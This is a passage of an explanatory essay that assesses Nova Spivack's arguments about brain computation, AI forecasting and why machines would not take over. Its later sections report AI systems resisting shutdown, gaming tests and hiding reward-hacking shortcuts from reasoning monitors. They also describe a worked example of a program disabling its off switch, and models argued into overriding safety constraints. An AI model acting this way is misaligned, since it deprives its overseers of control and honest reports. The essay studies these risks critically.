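Newer experiments have made the subject more respectable but haven't settled it. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that light emission from microtubules fits a collective quantum effect, even at room temperature. This result concerns how microtubules absorb and emit light, and doesn't show whether they compute. The same year, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the animals took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, but they do so many ordinary jobs in a neuron that the finding doesn't require a quantum explanation.

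Tegmark's objection applies more to Spivack's later view than to his earlier one. In the extracts at the P2P Foundation, Spivack says he is not claiming that the brain is a quantum computer, only that its smallest processors may be much smaller than neurons. These could work by ordinary chemistry. By 2018 he told Reese that he believed the brain was a quantum computer. He called this a hunch and agreed that science had no definitive answer. Reese asked why microtubules in the brain should differ from those in skin cells. Spivack answered that they need not, because the brain is "a learning machine that's wired into that layer". That claim needs evidence, and no experiment has shown that the states of individual tubulins carry the information a brain uses to think.

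Spivack's second argument, which needs no exotic physics, is that much of the brain's processing is chemical and takes place at synapses. These junctions between neurons greatly outnumber the neurons themselves. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (David Beniaguev and colleagues, 2021) supports him by showing that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. But the conventional estimate of 10¹⁶ already counts synapses, so this argument cannot account for a factor of 10¹².

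After reviewing the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, performs about 10¹⁵. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the capacity of roughly 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 15 million brains by Carlsmith's figure. Matching the world's population of about eight billion would take nine more doublings, or some 14 years at the 18-month pace. Spivack's century or two is therefore reasonable only if the brain does far more relevant computing than most estimates imply.

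Kurzweil responded to the quantum argument at the 2009 Summit, where Hameroff also spoke. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Kurzweil doubted that quantum phenomena play a part in brain processes, and said that a machine would not need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He was right about the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges talk for five minutes to a person and a program at once. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which runs on ordinary chips, to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

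### His forecasts and AI in 2026

Spivack told Reese in 2018 that the Singularity, "if it ever happens", was much further away than Kurzweil thought. He also made two nearer-term judgements, which are easier to check.

One of his predictions was an "AI winter" in venture capital. He said that within about a year a company would probably no longer get funding just by mentioning AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021* found that private investment in AI grew by about 6% in 2019 and 9% in 2020, while the number of newly funded companies fell. So investors became choosier, but there was no winter. Investment dipped after a peak in 2021, then rose far above that peak once chatbots became popular. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that professional-level forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion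 in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By his count they had reached $100 billion by July.

He also called machine learning "a form of fancy classification", in which a neural network compares data with patterns it has learned and outputs a set of probabilities. He saw no conceptual thinking in this and said that such networks could handle only situations they had already learned to recognise. He thought real intelligence would require a model of the world and the ability to reason about unfamiliar cases.

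This still holds as a description of the output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so in a formal sense it is a classifier. But Spivack wrongly inferred from the form of the output that the process behind it must be simple. A network has to keep track of the argument in a proof to predict the next line well, and developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

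Mathematics is a good test of his claim about unfamiliar cases, because the answer to an open problem can't be in the training data. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so the system was not repeating the prevailing view. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong contributor djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

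Such proofs make it harder to argue that difficult mathematics requires a quantum brain. They do not refute Penrose, who never denied that a computer could find a proof within a formal system.

Like Spivack, many other forecasters expected too little. Todd reviewed 18 months of more recent forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts were also too cautious. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still too low. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

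Spivack has partly revised his view of the technology. In *Cognition is All You Need*, a 2024 article, he no longer writes about mere classifiers, but he still finds chatbots weak at reasoning and at problems with many steps. He and his co-authors propose adding a separate layer of software above the language model to direct its work, which is close to what his own company sells. Part of this proposal has proved right, since AI agents do give a model memory, tools and programs that check its work. But much of the improvement in reasoning came from training the models themselves.

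In 2026 Spivack wrote about Gauss, an AI agent that had taken two weeks to translate a prize-winning proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions into more than 200,000 lines of code that a computer can check. He called the achievement remarkable and presented it as a collaboration between people and AI, in an essay whose title says that AI in mathematics changes "Everything — and Nothing". Another essay, *The Horse Has No Rider*, argues against giving swarms of agents a hard scientific problem and leaving them to work on it alone. He now credits these systems with much more ability than he did in 2018, and his remaining objection is to letting them work without human direction.

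## Does his case against a machine takeover hold up?

Spivack bases his case against a machine takeover mainly on his belief that machines will not be conscious. Even if he is right about that, his case can fail, because a system can do harm without experiencing anything. His claim that people are a greater danger than machines is easier to defend, although AI also gives dangerous people more power.

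### The argument of 2008

Spivack made the case in "How to Build the Global Mind", his reply to Kelly about the One Machine, which he posted on Twine, probably in the last days of October 2008. Twine later closed, but long extracts survive. The headline "Why the One Machine won't take over" comes from Bauwens, who introduced the argument as a demonstration that machines can't take over. Of machines exterminating humanity, Spivack himself wrote flatly, "It won't happen that way", although he hedged two of the steps towards that conclusion with "very likely". His reasoning was roughly this:

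1. Machines are not going to be conscious.
2. Without consciousness, they will very likely not become smart enough to exterminate humanity for a long time, if ever.
3. People will therefore remain the "witnesses and knowers" of what the One Machine does.
4. A system that only people witness will very likely serve and amplify them, not replace them.
5. People should therefore fear other people much more than they fear machines.

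Spivack gives no reason for the second step in the extracts. He came closest when he told Van Nuys that real AI would probably need something much more like a human body, connected to physical reality as he thinks a brain is. On that view, an ordinary program lacks whatever makes people both conscious and intelligent. He added that there was little need for such a machine: "We don't need to replace people, we already have them." That may be a reason not to build one, but many companies are trying to.

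But the same post contains the passage Futurismic quotes, about machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence "a billionfold". Such a machine would surely be smart enough to exterminate people. The two passages are consistent only if that machine is a very long way off, in which case the danger is only delayed.

By 2018 Spivack no longer tied intelligence to consciousness. He told Reese that consciousness was "a different thing altogether" and that people could build systems that mimic human intelligence without any knowing. This position is more consistent, but it removes his reason for thinking that unconscious machines will not be smart enough to be dangerous.

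### Capability and goals

In a comment at the P2P Foundation, a reader named Zbigniew Lukasiak made the basic objection that a takeover does not require consciousness. He wrote that machines "just need to replicate and be smart", and that those that replicate the most will win.

That conclusion is hasty, because wheat and dogs have spread around the world by being useful to people, and people also choose which programs to run. The objection is stronger for software that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission, as computer worms have done since the 1980s without any intelligence. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could have a similar effect even while people do the choosing, since companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI may beat those that don't.

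Spivack came close to accepting Lukasiak's conditions. He told Reese he was fairly confident that "truly intelligent systems" have an urge to reproduce, though he was talking about spreading intelligence through space, not about a takeover. He also told Reese that intelligence does not need consciousness. If both claims are right, an unconscious machine could be smart and have a tendency to replicate.

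The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published a more careful version of the objection earlier in 2008, in "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that a system that pursues goals by predicting the consequences of its actions will tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off because it cannot win games while it is off.

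Suppose a program gets 100 points for finishing a task and has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 45 points, or 90 if it disables the switch. A program that chooses the higher score will disable the switch, whether or not it feels anything. Its designers could subtract 50 points for tampering, which would reduce the expected score for disabling the switch to 40 and remove the incentive. The outcome depends on the program's goals, and the designers have to anticipate every kind of tampering that matters.

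The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point about goals in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore understand why people object to its goal and still pursue it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a possible future full of technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy them. For Bostrom, then, a lack of consciousness in machines would make a takeover worse and would not protect against one.

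Speakers at the Singularity Summit had raised some of these concerns before Spivack spoke there. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Bostrom's 2006 talk, "Artificial Intelligence and existential risks", and two talks from 2007, Omohundro's on self-improving AI and Yudkowsky's "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Friendly AI means powerful AI whose goals are good for people.

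Philosophers have criticised both parts of this case. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), argue that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which might include the ability to reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at finding means to a given goal. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), used decision theory to check which tendencies appear when an agent's desires are random. He found a bias towards preserving its desires and keeping options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. These criticisms weaken the claim that building a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. They give Spivack little support, because neither depends on whether machines are conscious.

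Spivack's later paper *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI* (May 2025) conflicts more directly with the orthogonality thesis. He thinks constraints imposed from outside have fundamental limitations, so he suggests basing AI ethics on logical necessities that would act as "natural laws" for rational agents. If he is right, a sufficiently rational machine would have reason to behave well whatever its designers wanted. But a machine can follow the logic of an ethical argument without having a goal that makes it act on the conclusion. *Metacognitive Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, another Spivack paper dated the same day, adds to this doubt by reporting experiments in which purely logical arguments about authority led models with advanced reasoning to override their safety constraints.

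In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025), the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen argues that an AI system's intelligence directly predicts how great a threat it could be, but its consciousness does not. He allows that consciousness might matter indirectly, either by making a machine easier to align with human values, perhaps through something like empathy, or by being necessary for certain abilities. The second possibility is a more modest form of Spivack's 2008 argument. To use it, Spivack would have to name an ability that a takeover requires and that no unconscious system can have.

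### How current models behave

Nobody has established whether today's AI models are conscious, but Spivack's argument has a problem either way. If they are conscious, his starting point is wrong. If they aren't, unconscious systems can already hide what they are doing and work around their instructions.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accident that shows how concealment can arise. Developers train a model by rewarding good results, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied by mistake to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The model could avoid this penalty by giving up shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning. Shortcuts that it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the rate of unmentioned ones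 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the higher score, so a model can learn to conceal shortcuts without any wish to deceive.

Cheating also varies greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports results from 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences in training are a more obvious explanation for this range than differences in consciousness. The low figures are encouraging because they suggest that developers can do a good deal about the problem.

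Researchers have also tested Omohundro's prediction about off switches. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models simple problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. Some models sabotaged the script, in up to 97% of runs in one condition. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then examined several of these models and attributed the sabotage to unclear instructions about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they clarified this, the models complied. The sabotage is therefore not good evidence of a drive to survive, though confusion about goals can still be dangerous in a more capable system.

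None of this is close to a takeover. Google also found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases the model tried to game its grading during training. The results are evidence against the idea that a system must be conscious before it can work against its developers' intentions. They cannot show how far a much more powerful system would take such behaviour. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic about this. One theme of his interview on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) is that developers "grow" AI systems more than they craft them, and that training may produce "alien drives" nobody chose.

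Spivack could reply that a model that games a test isn't really an agent. The biologist Johannes Jaeger defends a similar view in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He argues that living things set their own goals because they continually build and maintain themselves, while an algorithm gets its goals from outside. He also points out that computers isolate software from hardware, a division that organisms lack. This closely resembles Spivack's contrast between shielded programs and connected brains. Jaeger concludes that present kinds of AI are extremely unlikely to have true agency.

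Jaeger may be right about what agency is, but a system can still be dangerous when its goals come from someone else. A guided missile doesn't choose its target or care whether it hits. In 2023 an anonymous user set up an early AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the Web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing because it lacked the ability to carry out that goal.

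### Would a global brain serve people?

Spivack's other reason for optimism is that people will be the One Machine's witnesses, so it will work for their benefit. This doesn't follow, because people benefit from a system when they can control it or when it depends on them. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped cause a crash that briefly took about a trillion dollars off the value of American shares. People were the only witnesses, since the programs experienced nothing, but watching the crash on their screens did not protect them. The fall in a key futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading there for five seconds.

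The Machine's dependence on people gives Spivack a better argument, and it fits Kelly's condition that individual people must gain from the superorganism too. A 2008 Wired article, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *One Machine*, predicts that the Machine will depend on human minds for "a sustaining river of input". *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, an essay on Edge, similarly argues that intelligence gains power from every new connection, so intelligent machines would use what people contribute and have no reason to destroy them.

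This protects people only while their contribution is worth more than it costs. Developers now train models partly on problems that software can generate and mark, which reduces the need for human writing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, people could gradually lose influence without any machine rebelling, even if they still witnessed everything that happened.

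Kelly's original essay, *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, had already described the One Machine as not "really governed by humans at all". Spivack put people back into the system as its awareness, but this does not put them in charge. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel took up the related fear, which many people have, that a global mind would enslave them. He gave the standard answer that they would feel as free as they do now, even if the larger system influenced them unconsciously. This is not very reassuring, since people who feel free may still be unable to change a system that harms them.

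Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea of a collective mind to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They point out that most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive as a single system. They describe another possibility, a "patchwork AGI", in which many agents with limited skills reach that level by working together. One agent might find information, another write software and a third buy computing time. A developer could test each agent separately and find nothing dangerous, because the dangerous ability exists only when the agents are combined.

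Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another in controlled markets with limited connections to the outside economy. Records of every transaction would let people trace what happened, and agents would build reputations that affect what others allow them to do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. They may fail to coordinate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict, or collude against people's interests.

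This is awkward for Spivack because he has argued since 2004 that intelligence can arise from billions of processors without anyone directing it. He presented this as a strength of the global brain. If he is right, a network of agents could also become capable of things that nobody planned, and it would not be safer even if the agents had no awareness, as he believes.

### People as the greater danger

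Spivack's comparison between people and machines is the most defensible part of the post. People have killed millions of other people on purpose, and no AI system has a comparable record. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) treats AI as one case of a general problem: a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. David Wood, who wrote the long account of the 2008 Summit, is closer to Spivack in his dw2 blog post *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025). Unlike Spivack, he fears both the AI and the few people who will control near-AGI systems, and he argues that those people deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling the AI.

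Spivack has acted on his concern about human-made catastrophe. He co-founded and chairs the Arch Mission Foundation, a charity that stores copies of human knowledge where they might survive the end of civilisation. According to his *Biography*, its first permanent library in space went into orbit around the Sun in 2018 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy test flight. A 30-million-page library crash-landed on the Moon in 2019 with the Israeli spacecraft Beresheet, and another archive landed there successfully in 2024. The pages are etched on nickel plates designed to last for billions of years. The project backs up records, so it would help whoever came after a catastrophe more than the people who lived through it.

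When he explained the project to Reese, Spivack named a comet or meteor impact and three human-made dangers: nuclear war, disastrous genetic modification and "gray goo". He said there were many more human-made risks but did not mention AI. He was giving examples, so the omission doesn't show what he thought about AI risk in 2018.

Spivack also included grey goo, tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything they can use as raw material. Such machines would need neither consciousness nor much intelligence. By including them, Spivack accepted that unconscious machines might destroy humanity, a possibility he had dismissed in his post on the One Machine. He could still call grey goo a human danger because people would have built it, but by that reasoning a disaster caused by AI would be a human danger too.

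Since 2025 he has written about AI risk much more directly. *The Core Principles of AI for Good* (May 2025) proposes five "Prime Directives" as an ethical foundation for AGI. In another post, *The Quiet Part Out Loud*, Spivack calls autonomous AI agents an existential threat to computer security and complains that no one is prepared for it. He writes that this "should terrify anyone who understands it", and that AI researchers, security professionals and intelligence agencies are only whispering about it. This is compatible with his view that people are the main danger, because criminals and governments can direct AI agents, but it is much harder to reconcile with his 2008 prediction that machines would be glorified video cameras.

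His recent writing on safety is mostly about how to design AI systems and recognise their limits. None of the post titles in his AI archive mentions legislation, a treaty or a pause in development, and his general optimism is not enough to infer his position on these.

Spivack's company, Mindcorp, uses the word "superintelligence", but that doesn't show what he thinks about a takeover either. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, and Mindcorp's software for mixed teams of people and agents doesn't meet that definition. The software fits Spivack's belief that people should stay in charge, but Mindcorp's customers could give the agents more independence whenever it saved them money, whatever he believes about consciousness.
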